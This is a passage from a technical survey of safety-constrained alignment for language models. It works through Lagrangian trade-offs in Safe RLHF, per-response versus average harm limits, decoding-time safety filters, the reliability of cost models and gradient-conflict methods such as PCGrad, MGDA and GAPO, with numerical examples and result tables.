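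Qiu and colleagues point out that one still cannot always select a particular mixture of actions by choosing weights. Suppose one action scores 0.2 and 0.8 on two objectives and another scores 0.8 and 0.2. Their mixtures all lie on a straight edge of the frontier, so they tie under equal weights, and one of the pure actions wins under any other weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend Chebyshev scalarisation.

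A KL penalty also solves the problem, because it makes the best policy unique. If the reference model picks each action half the time and β = 0.1, putting a weight of 0.5 on the first objective gives the first action a probability of 50%. Lowering the weight to 0.4 raises this to 77%, and lowering it to 0.3 raises it to 92%. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce unevenly spaced policies. *SURF* (2026) is about choosing weights that spread the policies evenly.

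Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Zhong and colleagues trained models for up to ten objectives and reported convex frontiers, as their theory predicted. The models are old and small, but *ParetoHqD* objects only that concave frontiers may arise in alignment, without showing that they do.

### Where the objection returns

A real network has a fixed number of weights and may be unable to represent the mixture it needs. Suppose a network can only comply fully every time, give the vague warning every time or refuse every time. With a budget of zero and no KL penalty, its best permitted policy is the vague warning, which has a reward of 0. The dual function's minimum is 0.71, at λ = 4/7, and the difference between these two values is called a duality gap. At that λ, full compliance and refusal tie for the highest score, so a search for the right multiplier would never lead to the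 vague warning.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap is small when the network is flexible enough. Their parametrisation gap, ν, is the largest error the network must make when it imitates any possible policy. For every policy, some setting of the weights must match its probabilities to within ν, adding up the differences over all responses, and must also match its KL divergence from the reference model to within ν. They show that

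duality gap ≤ ( M + β + M · λ ) · ν

where M is the largest absolute value of any score and λ comes from a slightly stricter version of the problem. With M = 10, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and ν = 0.01, the duality gap is at most about 0.2.

The guarantee for safety is much weaker, because it depends on the square root of ν and on how much the safety scores vary. With the same numbers and a standard deviation of 3 for the safety scores, the guarantee allows one-shot training to miss the ideal policy's average safety by about 6 points. Zhang and colleagues consider a small ν reasonable because large networks can approximate almost any function and aligned models stay close to the reference model. But no one has measured ν for a real model, and its definition covers every possible policy, however strange. Zhong and colleagues' theorem about *Panacea* makes a stronger assumption, that the model can represent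 every distribution of responses. They call it easy to satisfy, although their method trains only a small set of added weights.

The problem also recurs when software chooses deterministically. If best-of-N draws all three answers in the table and ranks them by r − λc, it will never return the vague warning. Since the software has both scores, it could instead discard every response with a positive cost and return the most helpful of the rest, which here is the vague warning. The code change is small, but the developer would have to decide what to do when every response is harmful.

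Finally, the average may be the wrong measure. If no harmful answer is acceptable, the mixture's 36% chance of full compliance rules it out, and the vague warning is again the best answer available.

### Weights, thresholds and strict priority

*Panacea* trains one model for all possible weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so the user can choose the trade-off instead of accepting a fixed one. It adds a small set of parameters to each layer and inserts the user's preferences, say 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, as numbers that control how strongly parts of that set act. During training, the preferences change at random from batch to batch, so the finished model can follow new ones without retraining.

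Letting users set the weights makes sense for humour or formality but is risky for safety, because someone planning a theft could set the weight on harmlessness to zero. ProSocialAlign avoids this by letting users weigh only sensitivity, empathy, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness, while the developer sets the strength of harm reduction.

A threshold on harm partly removes the trade between helpfulness and safety. Below the limit, the developer cares only about helpfulness, and above it, no amount of helpfulness makes up for the harm. A lexicographic order is stricter, because the safer response is always preferred and helpfulness decides only between equally safe ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for an order of this kind. "Non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.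 In the paper's example, a robot may refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee because doing so would break the higher rule against killing.

Strict priority causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Every car journey carries some risk of death, so a robot that put avoiding even the smallest risk ahead of every other aim would never drive. The paper accepts that such rules are much harder to apply to vague instructions and uncertain outcomes, but argues that they can still work if other systems can bring the robot to a safe state. Precise scores cause a similar problem, because a cost model will almost never give two responses exactly the same cost. A response with a cost of −3.001 would rank above one with a cost of −3.000, however much less helpful it was. In practice, a lexicographic rule needs a threshold or coarse categories.

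In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) try to apply such an order to language models. They argue that optimising harmlessness fully before turning to helpfulness is infeasible for a neural network, so they build the order into the training data. The model writes several responses to each prompt, rates them for both qualities and writes an improved version. In each preference pair, the safer response is preferred, or the more helpful one if both are equally safe.

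The training loss reintroduces a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and safety, because it weights each pair by the difference between the *sums* of the two ratings. If the winner is two points safer and two points less helpful, the sums are equal and the pair has a weight of zero, so pairs like this, where the order of priority matters most, contribute nothing to training.

The results also fit a threshold better than strict priority. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o rated models based on Llama-3.1-8B as follows:

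| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA | 8.85 | 6.22 |

If harmlessness always took priority over helpfulness, supervised fine-tuning would be the best method. SPA is better only if its harmlessness score of 8.85 is safe enough, or if its extra helpfulness makes up for the lost harmlessness.

ProSocialAlign has an even weaker claim to strict priority. Its method subtracts a multiple of a harm vector from the model's weights and then multiplies two sets of probabilities. These steps can make harmful tokens less likely, but they don't give any token a probability of zero. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless describe hard constraints that "zero out" token paths that violate policy.

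### The case for a single number

Any choice between two answers implies something about how much helpfulness a person would trade for harmlessness. Someone who prefers the SPA model to the fine-tuned one gives up 0.94 points of harmlessness for 3.02 points of helpfulness, so one point of harmlessness is worth at most 3.2 points of helpfulness to them. Even strict priority for safety can be written as a weighted sum. If both ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, multiplying safety by 10 and adding helpfulness gives exactly the lexicographic order, because a one-point lead in safety adds 10 to the total, while helpfulness ratings can differ by at most 9.

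Thresholds also look less principled when the scores are noisy. Under the cost model's own assumptions, a response with a cost of 0.1 has about a 52% chance of being more harmful than the borderline response, and one with a cost of −0.1 has about a 48% chance. A strict cutoff at zero forbids the first and allows the second, despite this small difference. A weighted sum penalizes them almost equally, but it can also give the same score to very different answers. With λ = 1, a safe answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 scores 3, and so does a harmful one with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1.

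People can at least examine and dispute a stated λ. Because both scorers use the Bradley-Terry model, λ = 1 means, fairly concretely, that an advantage in helpfulness that 73% of annotators would notice makes up for a disadvantage in harm that 73% would notice. This holds only for a particular pair of scorers, so λ isn't comparable between projects that trained their own scorers.

Chittepu and colleagues call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". It rose steeply under their strictest budgets, and a developer who sees such a rise can ask whether the last bit of safety is worth the lost helpfulness. Single-verdict labels and a hidden-state direction also involve a trade-off, but neither gives the developer a measure of it.

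## Does a limit on average harm protect each conversation?

A policy can meet a limit on average harm and still give some users a harmful answer. In the three-answer example, the best policy under a budget of zero gives the harmful answer, A, 36% of the time, because B and C offset its cost.

A developer could remove A altogether. The same formula then gives B a probability of 0.92 and C a probability of 0.08, and the average reward falls from 1.18 to 0.83. The table compares removing A with using a tighter budget that gives the same average cost.

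| Rule | A | B | C | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Average cost at most −1.08 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −1.08 | 0.56 |
| No harmful answers | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | −1.08 | 0.83 |

Under the tighter budget, the policy still produces A about one time in twenty. It also gives C, the least helpful answer, a quarter of the probability, because C's very low cost offsets A's cost in the average. The tighter budget's one advantage is that the policy stays closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.52 instead of 0.95.

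A very safe response to one prompt can also offset a harmful response to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They imagine two prompts whose responses have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. They also started training from a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

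### Penalising harm without credit for safety

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), Peng and colleagues' remedy, replaces each negative cost with zero before taking the average:

min over π, max over λ > 0, of: −E[ r(x, y) ] + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + λ · E[ max( c(x, y), 0 ) ]

In the three-answer example, the new average is 0.36 × 2 = 0.73, since B and C contribute nothing. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the strict goal that Safe RLHF relaxed, in which every response must have a cost of zero or less. If a policy gives any harmful response a positive probability, the last average is positive and raising λ makes the expression grow without limit, so only a policy that never produces a harmful response has a finite value.

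A finite λ comes close to this but doesn't reach it. In the example, A has a probability of 7% when λ is 2 and 0.02% when λ is 5. B stays about eleven times as likely as C throughout, so the penalty doesn't push the model towards the unhelpful answer the way a tighter budget does.

During training, λ rises by a small multiple of the batch's average of max(c, 0). That average can't be negative, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control. They also split each batch into safe and harmful responses. PPO maximizes only reward on the safe responses, and on the harmful ones it combines reward and cost as Safe RLHF does.

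RePO therefore guarantees that each response is safe according to the cost model, but only if the policy is ideal, λ is unlimited, and every prompt has some safe response. A real network trained with a capped λ will still produce some harmful text.

The RePO experiments used Alpaca-7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, both small and now dated. They compared RePO with several methods, including SACPO, which applies DPO for helpfulness and safety in separate stages.

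| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| with SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 after supervised fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| with SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
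| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, safe responses offset harmful ones in the average. The Llama model's average cost was almost seven points below zero, but 23% of its responses were harmful. RePO reduced this to 9% and slightly raised the average reward, whereas Safe RLHF lowered the reward. The cost model that produced these safety rates also guided training for RePO and, on the Llama model, for Safe RLHF. The rates may therefore make both methods look safer than they are compared with SACPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Safety rates were much lower when GPT-4 was the judge, but mostly on different prompts, so the gap doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors.

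### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a similar penalty but take the average first:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · max( E[ c(x, y) ] − τ, 0 )

The order matters in the three-answer example, where the average cost is already zero, so the penalty is also zero and A keeps its 36%. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every response would make optimisation brittle.

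The method removes the search for λ. Its theorem is that if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the budget by at most ε on average. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. Doubling the required λ to 2R/ε removes the need for this assumption. In the three-answer example, any fixed λ above 0.637 would give the same policy as enforcing the budget.

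With λ fixed at 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. In theory, even a very large λ should not cause this loss, because the penalty disappears once average harm is within the limit. Noisy batch averages may explain the loss, since they can switch on a large penalty when the true average is within the limit.

Offsetting is less of a problem with Pandit and colleagues' cost model because its scores lie between 0 and 1, so no response can be safe enough to make up for many harmful ones. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more. A looser limit of 0.5 removes this protection, since half of the responses could score 1. Safe RLHF's costs have no minimum, so a limit on their average doesn't restrict the share of responses that can score high.

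In 1,172 comparisons, people judged the new model less harmful than Safe RLHF 677 times and more harmful 455 times. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, and left separating the two effects to future work.

### Confidence about the average

A model can also seem to meet its budget by luck, if the prompts used to measure it were unusually easy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method they call HC-RLHF:

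1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set.
2. Train under a stricter limit, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most τ.
3. Run the trained model on the safety set and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. Release the model only if the bound is within budget. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

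For m held-out responses with average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the bound is

c̄ + t · s / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted chance of error. The guarantee is that the method releases a model with an average cost above τ with probability at most δ. Releasing nothing counts as safe.

This guarantee covers only the average. Suppose a developer tests 4,000 responses with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, and their costs have a standard deviation of 10. The bound is then about 0.2 above the measured average cost, so a model with an average of −0.21 would pass. If its costs followed a bell curve, about 49% of its responses would be harmful.

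The calculation also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of responses, and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The second assumption is much harder to defend, because attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the loss terms that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses in Safe RLHF. Adding a constant to every cost would therefore leave the training loss unchanged but could make a failing model meet the budget.

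In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never released a model that was over budget. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence), so this supports the guarantee without testing it severely. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would stop a bad model. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.2, with one run per budget, HC-RLHF met all five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

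The safety test doesn't depend on how a developer made the model safe, so it would work equally well for a frozen model with a steering method attached.

### Comparing whole distributions

Quantiles of cost give more information about the worst responses than the average does. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's costs with the reference model's at every quantile. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.9) separates the worst 10% from the rest. If every quantile of the new model is at or below the reference model's, the new model is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that its share of responses above any cost threshold is no larger than the reference model's.

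This would be a strong guarantee, but their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), enforces something weaker:

∫ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

The left side adds up the improvements over all quantiles and leaves out any quantile that got worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 90% of the new model's responses have a cost of −12 and the other 10% have a cost of 20. The total improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a target of κ = 10, but one in ten of the new model's responses is far more harmful than any of the reference model's.

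This constraint is weaker than a limit on the average. If the average cost falls by at least κ, the improvements alone must add up to at least κ, but the reverse isn't true. The constraint ignores the side of the distribution that got worse, whereas RePO's penalty ignores the safe side. The researchers' corollary guarantees lower risk only if the deteriorations are small enough, and they say these typically approach zero as training converges.

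RAD's more useful feature is a weight, w(q), inside the integral. If only the top tenth of quantiles has weight, RAD targets the average cost of the worst 10% of responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The model in the example would fail this version because its worst tenth had not improved.

RAD trains the model by sampling responses, scoring and ranking their costs, and comparing them with the reference model's costs. An approximation from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, makes the comparison differentiable. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses for lowering the cost quantiles, and a multiplier adjusts this reward's weight, as in Safe RLHF.

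The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10 and a matching budget of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. RAD reached 97% with the CVaR weighting but only 92% with equal weights, as one might expect from the weaker constraint. The CVaR model produced fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF even though its average cost, which is the statistic Safe RLHF limits, was higher.

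The CVaR model was somewhat less helpful as a result, winning fewer than half of the reward comparisons with Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model as less harmful 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Guarantees during decoding

A decoder can check each response as it is generated, so it seems better able to protect individual conversations. Einbinder and colleagues use V, the probability that a response will be safe if the frozen model writes the rest. At each step, their method removes every token that would take V below a minimum, m, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

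Suppose the values after "Car thieves often" are 0.3 for "use", 0.95 for "target" and 0.9 for "get". With m = 0.5, the filter deletes "use", and the probabilities of "target" and "get" rise from 30% and 10% to 75% and 25%. Their ratio doesn't change, whereas exponential reweighting would also raise the probability of "target" relative to "get".

Einbinder and colleagues prove that any partial response the filter allows has a probability of at least m of ending safely. With exact values, the filter would make every response safe, as long as the prompt itself had a value of at least m. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the filter would reject any token that completed a harmful response. It would also never run out of permitted tokens, because the value of a text is the average of the values one token later, and at least one of those must be as high as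 the average.

They also limit how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If p is the frozen model's probability of answering a prompt safely, the share of safe responses disturbed is at most

m / (1 − m) × the average of (1 − p)/p over prompts, weighted towards those the model usually answers safely

If p is 0.9 for every prompt, this is 11% for m = 0.5 and 44% for m = 0.8, because a response that ends safely seldom passes through a point where it looks likely to end badly.

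Nobody has exact values of V, however, so the researchers train a small network to estimate them from the model's hidden states. Neither proof holds for these estimates. The researchers recover the second guarantee, that the filter leaves safe text alone, in a weaker form. They use a held-out set of safe responses to choose m so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of such responses. They don't recover the first guarantee. The software also samples a limited number of candidate tokens, and if all of them fall below m, it uses the best one anyway.

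The filter still worked fairly well. On three sets of prompts, it raised the share of harmless responses from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% each, while controlled decoding reached 91%, 80% and 89%. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, so these figures partly measure agreement with that judge. With random noise added to the value estimates, filtering remained ahead in nearly every test. On one dataset, however, moderately heavy noise lowered its harmless rate from 94% to 85%, while controlled decoding's rate did not fall. The filter seems to stay ahead more because it starts from a higher rate than because it resists noise better.

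Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, instead sets a budget for each response. It tracks the remaining budget, z, which falls by the cost of each new piece of text. (The full formula also includes a discount factor close to 1.) If z reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty.

By their theorem, if some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. Exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, so any positive probability of doing so would make the average infinite. The guarantee covers every response, and harmless text later in a response can't offset harmful text earlier on. But it requires costs that are never negative. The experiments used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project whose raw scores don't satisfy this condition, since the reported average costs are often below zero.

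The software approximates the best policy by search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best quarter and repeats. In one version, a small trained network predicts whether each response will finish within budget. The software replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and if no continuation passes after two attempts, it continues the search with ones that failed.

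With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within budget, up from 29.47% without steering. On Beaver-v3 it reached 100%. The theorem's "almost surely" guarantee therefore doesn't always hold for the search used in practice, which left about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses over budget.

The same experiment gives more evidence against relying on averages. Best-of-500 with a fixed multiplier of 5 lowered Alpaca's average cost to −1.27, but only 52.17% of its responses stayed within budget. InferenceGuard without the trained network had a higher average cost, −0.63, but kept 88.14% of responses within budget. The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders, although they aren't on the same scale because the budget applies to costs accumulated over a response.

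### How far the cost model can be trusted

All these guarantees apply to a score, so they don't cover harm that the cost model, or the network that estimates safety, fails to detect. Even on their own test data, Safe RLHF's later cost models give about one response in seven a cost with the wrong sign.

Pandit and colleagues found a much larger problem with one of these cost models. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF model and evaluated them with two cost models. Human experts then checked the responses.

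| Cost model | Responses it marked safe | Confirmed safe by experts | Judged unsafe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The Safe RLHF cost model marked at least 628 safe responses as harmful. According to Pandit and colleagues, it reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave a positive cost to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07 and 0.32 on two sets of responses, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 for the new model.

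These results are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' test, in which a Safe RLHF cost model marked over 90% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The two tests used different prompts. Pandit and colleagues took theirs from their own dataset, which includes many jailbreaks and resembles their cost model's training data. They also label any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. By that standard, even a broad overview of car-theft methods might count as harmful, so the two cost models differ partly in what they are meant to measure.

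Pandit and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for the sensitivity to alarming words. They argue that as the number of responses grows, the comparisons outnumber the safe-or-harmful labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as harmful. In their example, a safe response ends up with a cost of 0.1 because it repeatedly loses to an even safer one whose cost stays at −0.9. But Safe RLHF's loss includes a safety term for both responses in every pair, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. With one safety term per comparison, the response's cost would be −0.45, which correctly marks it as safe. The sensitivity may be real, but this argument doesn't explain it.

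False alarms mainly make a model overcautious, but marking a harmful response as safe is more serious for the guarantees. The two cost models made this error about equally often, with experts judging roughly 9% of the responses that each marked safe to be unsafe. Even a decoder that always returned a response with an acceptable score could therefore return a harmful one about one time in eleven on prompts like these. The rate could be higher if the decoder also searched for the most helpful response under the limit, because such a search tends to find responses whose harm the cost model underestimates.

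A developer can test for harm without relying on a cost model by applying HC-RLHF's idea of a held-out test to human verdicts instead of cost scores. If people examined 300 randomly chosen responses and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's responses were harmful. That bound would hold only for similar prompts and for harms that the reviewers could recognise.

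## What happens when the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

When the gradients conflict, a training step that makes a model safer can also make it less helpful. The multiplier λ determines which objective takes priority, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Several algorithms instead search for a step that improves both. A frozen model steered during decoding takes no training steps, so its conflicts arise between the scores of candidate tokens and in the training of the model that guides it.

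### A conflict in two dimensions

Suppose a language model has only two weights. Its helpfulness gradient is g_h = (1, 0), so increasing the first weight makes it more helpful and changing the second does not affect helpfulness. Its safety gradient is g_s = (−0.6, 0.8). The gradients conflict because their inner product, 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, is negative.

With λ = 2, the weighted safety gradient is (−1.2, 1.6) and the sum of the two gradients is (−0.2, 1.6). A small step along this sum raises safety at a rate of 1.4 but lowers helpfulness at a rate of 0.2. With λ = 1, the sum would be (0.4, 0.8), and both would rise at a rate of 0.4. Both objectives improve for any λ between 0.6 and 1.67. Changing λ doesn't change the angle between the gradients, but a value below this range makes the model less safe, and a value above it makes the model less helpful.

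Losing some helpfulness isn't necessarily a mistake, because Safe RLHF raises λ, the weight on safety, when the model exceeds its limit on harm. At the best policy for a given λ, the helpfulness gradient and the weighted safety gradient (each with its share of the KL penalty) sum to zero, since otherwise another step would raise the total. Unless both are zero, they point in opposite directions, so conflict is unavoidable at the end of training. An algorithm that handles conflicts can therefore only affect how training reaches the frontier between helpfulness and safety and where on it training stops.

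Some conflicts come from the labels. If the more helpful of two responses is also the more harmful, the DPO losses for the two objectives depend on the same difference in log-probabilities but with opposite signs, so no step can reduce both. Other conflicts arise because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. A step that teaches it to refuse questions about bombs may also make it refuse chemistry homework. A different step might avoid that side effect, so a better algorithm can help more with this kind of conflict.

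### Removing the conflicting part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad. If g_h · g_s is negative, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_h′ = g_h − ( g_h · g_s / ‖g_s‖² ) · g_s

g_s′ = g_s − ( g_s · g_h / ‖g_h‖² ) · g_h

It then adds the results. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them alone.

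With the weighted safety gradient (−1.2, 1.6), the helpfulness gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−1.2, 1.6) = (0.64, 0.48), and the safety gradient becomes (0, 1.6). Their sum, (0.64, 2.08), raises helpfulness at a rate of 0.64 and safety at a rate of 1.28.

Yu and colleagues don't regard conflict as harmful in itself, because the plain sum is still the correct direction for improving the total. They argue that it causes trouble when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply. Training then overestimates the gain on the dominant objective and underestimates the loss on the other. They prove that, under certain conditions, one projected step leaves a lower total loss than one ordinary step. One condition is that

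cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / ( ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² )

where φ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, the left side is −0.6 and the right side is −0.8, so the theorem promises nothing. The condition would hold for λ of 3 or more, but the theorem also requires high curvature and a large enough step.

Projection makes a budget harder to enforce because it limits how much weight safety can get relative to helpfulness. The step (0.64, 2.08) equals 2.2 g_h + 2.6 g_s, which has the same direction as an ordinary weighted sum with λ = 1.18. For any λ in this example, projection replaces λ with (λ + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6λ), which never exceeds 1.67. Even if Safe RLHF raised λ to 100 because the model was far over budget, the projected step would not give up any helpfulness.

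The multiplier λ still affects the projected step. According to *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of neural networks for physics, that step depends on the square of the gradients' relative size. In the example, doubling λ from 2 to 4 doubles the rate at which safety improves and leaves the rate for helpfulness at 0.64, at least for very small steps.

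If the gradients are exactly opposed, projection reduces both to zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex objectives, PCGrad reaches either the optimum of their sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect minibatch noise to prevent an exact standstill. But a model could in principle get stuck on the Pareto frontier while still violating the safety constraint, and raising λ would not move it.

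Two recent papers on other kinds of fine-tuning describe further limits. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies projection to AI agents, notes that the geometry guarantees nothing about steps of a realistic size. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that its theorems cover the raw step, but its experiments pass that step to AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's change separately. If AdamW doubled the first number in (0.64, 2.08) and quartered the second, the step would become (1.28, 0.52), which would make the model less safe.

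### Finding a step that improves both

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

minimise ‖ α · g₁ + (1 − α) · g₂ ‖², with α between 0 and 1

If the shortest vector is zero, no small step improves both objectives, and training stops. Otherwise, a small step along the vector improves both. In the example with λ = 2, α is 0.70 and the step is (0.35, 0.48).

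Raising λ unexpectedly shifts the MGDA step towards helpfulness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate. If λ doubles the scale of the safety objective, equal progress on that scale means half as much actual progress on safety. The step then matches a weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.85, compared with 1 when λ is 1.

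Li and colleagues correct this imbalance by rescaling the gradients first. Their method, GAPO, divides each one by a power of its own length,

g_i / ‖g_i‖^p, with p = 1 or p = 2

and then applies MGDA. Progress on each objective is then proportional to the p-th power of its gradient's length, so an objective that still has far to go gets more attention. With p = 1, every gradient has length one and λ drops out altogether. With p = 2 and two conflicting gradients, the step has the same direction as PCGrad's.

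Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from the weighted sum and correct it. Their method, RACO, uses a separate DPO loss for each objective, so it needs no reward or cost model. The user chooses weights w_i that add up to 1, and the update is

G = g₀ + c · ‖g₀‖ · G̃ / ‖G̃‖, where g₀ = Σ wᵢ gᵢ and G̃ = Σ min(pᵢ, wᵢ) gᵢ

The number c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction relative to g₀. The coefficients p_i come from an older method, conflict-averse gradient descent, which searches within that limit for the step whose smallest improvement across the objectives is as large as possible. This can give most of the correction to an objective the user hardly cares about, so RACO caps each p_i at the weight the user gave that objective.

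The table applies each rule to the same two gradients, with steps of equal length so that the gains are comparable. For RACO, the weights are one-third and two-thirds, which corresponds to λ = 2, and c is 0.4.

| Rule | Equivalent λ | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.00 | −0.12 | 0.87 |
| PCGrad | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| MGDA | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
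| GAPO, p = 2 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| RACO | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With two objectives, each rule amounts to choosing a new λ at every step, so the same direction could come from a weighted sum. Any advantage must come from changing the weight during training or from choosing a better weight than the developer would have.

### Results for GAPO

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on preference data from the Safe RLHF project. They scored its responses with the first Beaver reward and cost models, using the negative of the cost score as the measure of harmlessness.

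| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| PPO for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| PPO for safety | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.79% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

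GAPO beat Safe RLHF on every measure, but the comparison is weak evidence about constraints. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the starting model already came close to meeting the limit. That model's average cost was −1.78, so if the limit was zero, as in their statement of the problem, the constraint didn't require the model to become safer. A limit of about −8 would have been a fairer test. A small λ should also have made Safe RLHF about as helpful as PPO trained for helpfulness alone, but it was much less helpful, so the Safe RLHF run may simply have gone badly.

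Fast RL adjusts the weights on the two rewards during training and leaves the gradients alone, yet it did about as well as MGDA. GAPO's further gain must therefore come from rescaling the gradients. With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO gives both rescaled gradients the same weight, so it reduces to averaging two gradients of equal length.

A second experiment compared applying fixed weights to rescaled gradients with applying them to the rewards. Rescaling worked better when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but weighting the rewards worked slightly better when the weights were lopsided (0.2 and 0.8).

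Two features of the study also weaken its results. The same scorers trained and graded the models, although GAPO with p = 1 still did better than Safe RLHF when GPT-4o judged responses to 129 everyday prompts and 83 attack prompts. To save memory, GAPO compares the two objectives' gradients only in the network's last layer. The gradients could agree there and conflict in earlier layers, so the proof that each step improves both objectives doesn't cover the whole network.

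### Results for RACO

Chen and colleagues tested newer but still small four-billion-parameter models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They trained each on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, using five weightings. As measured by the Beaver scorers, RACO generally gave a better trade-off than either a plain weighted sum of DPO losses or AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model.

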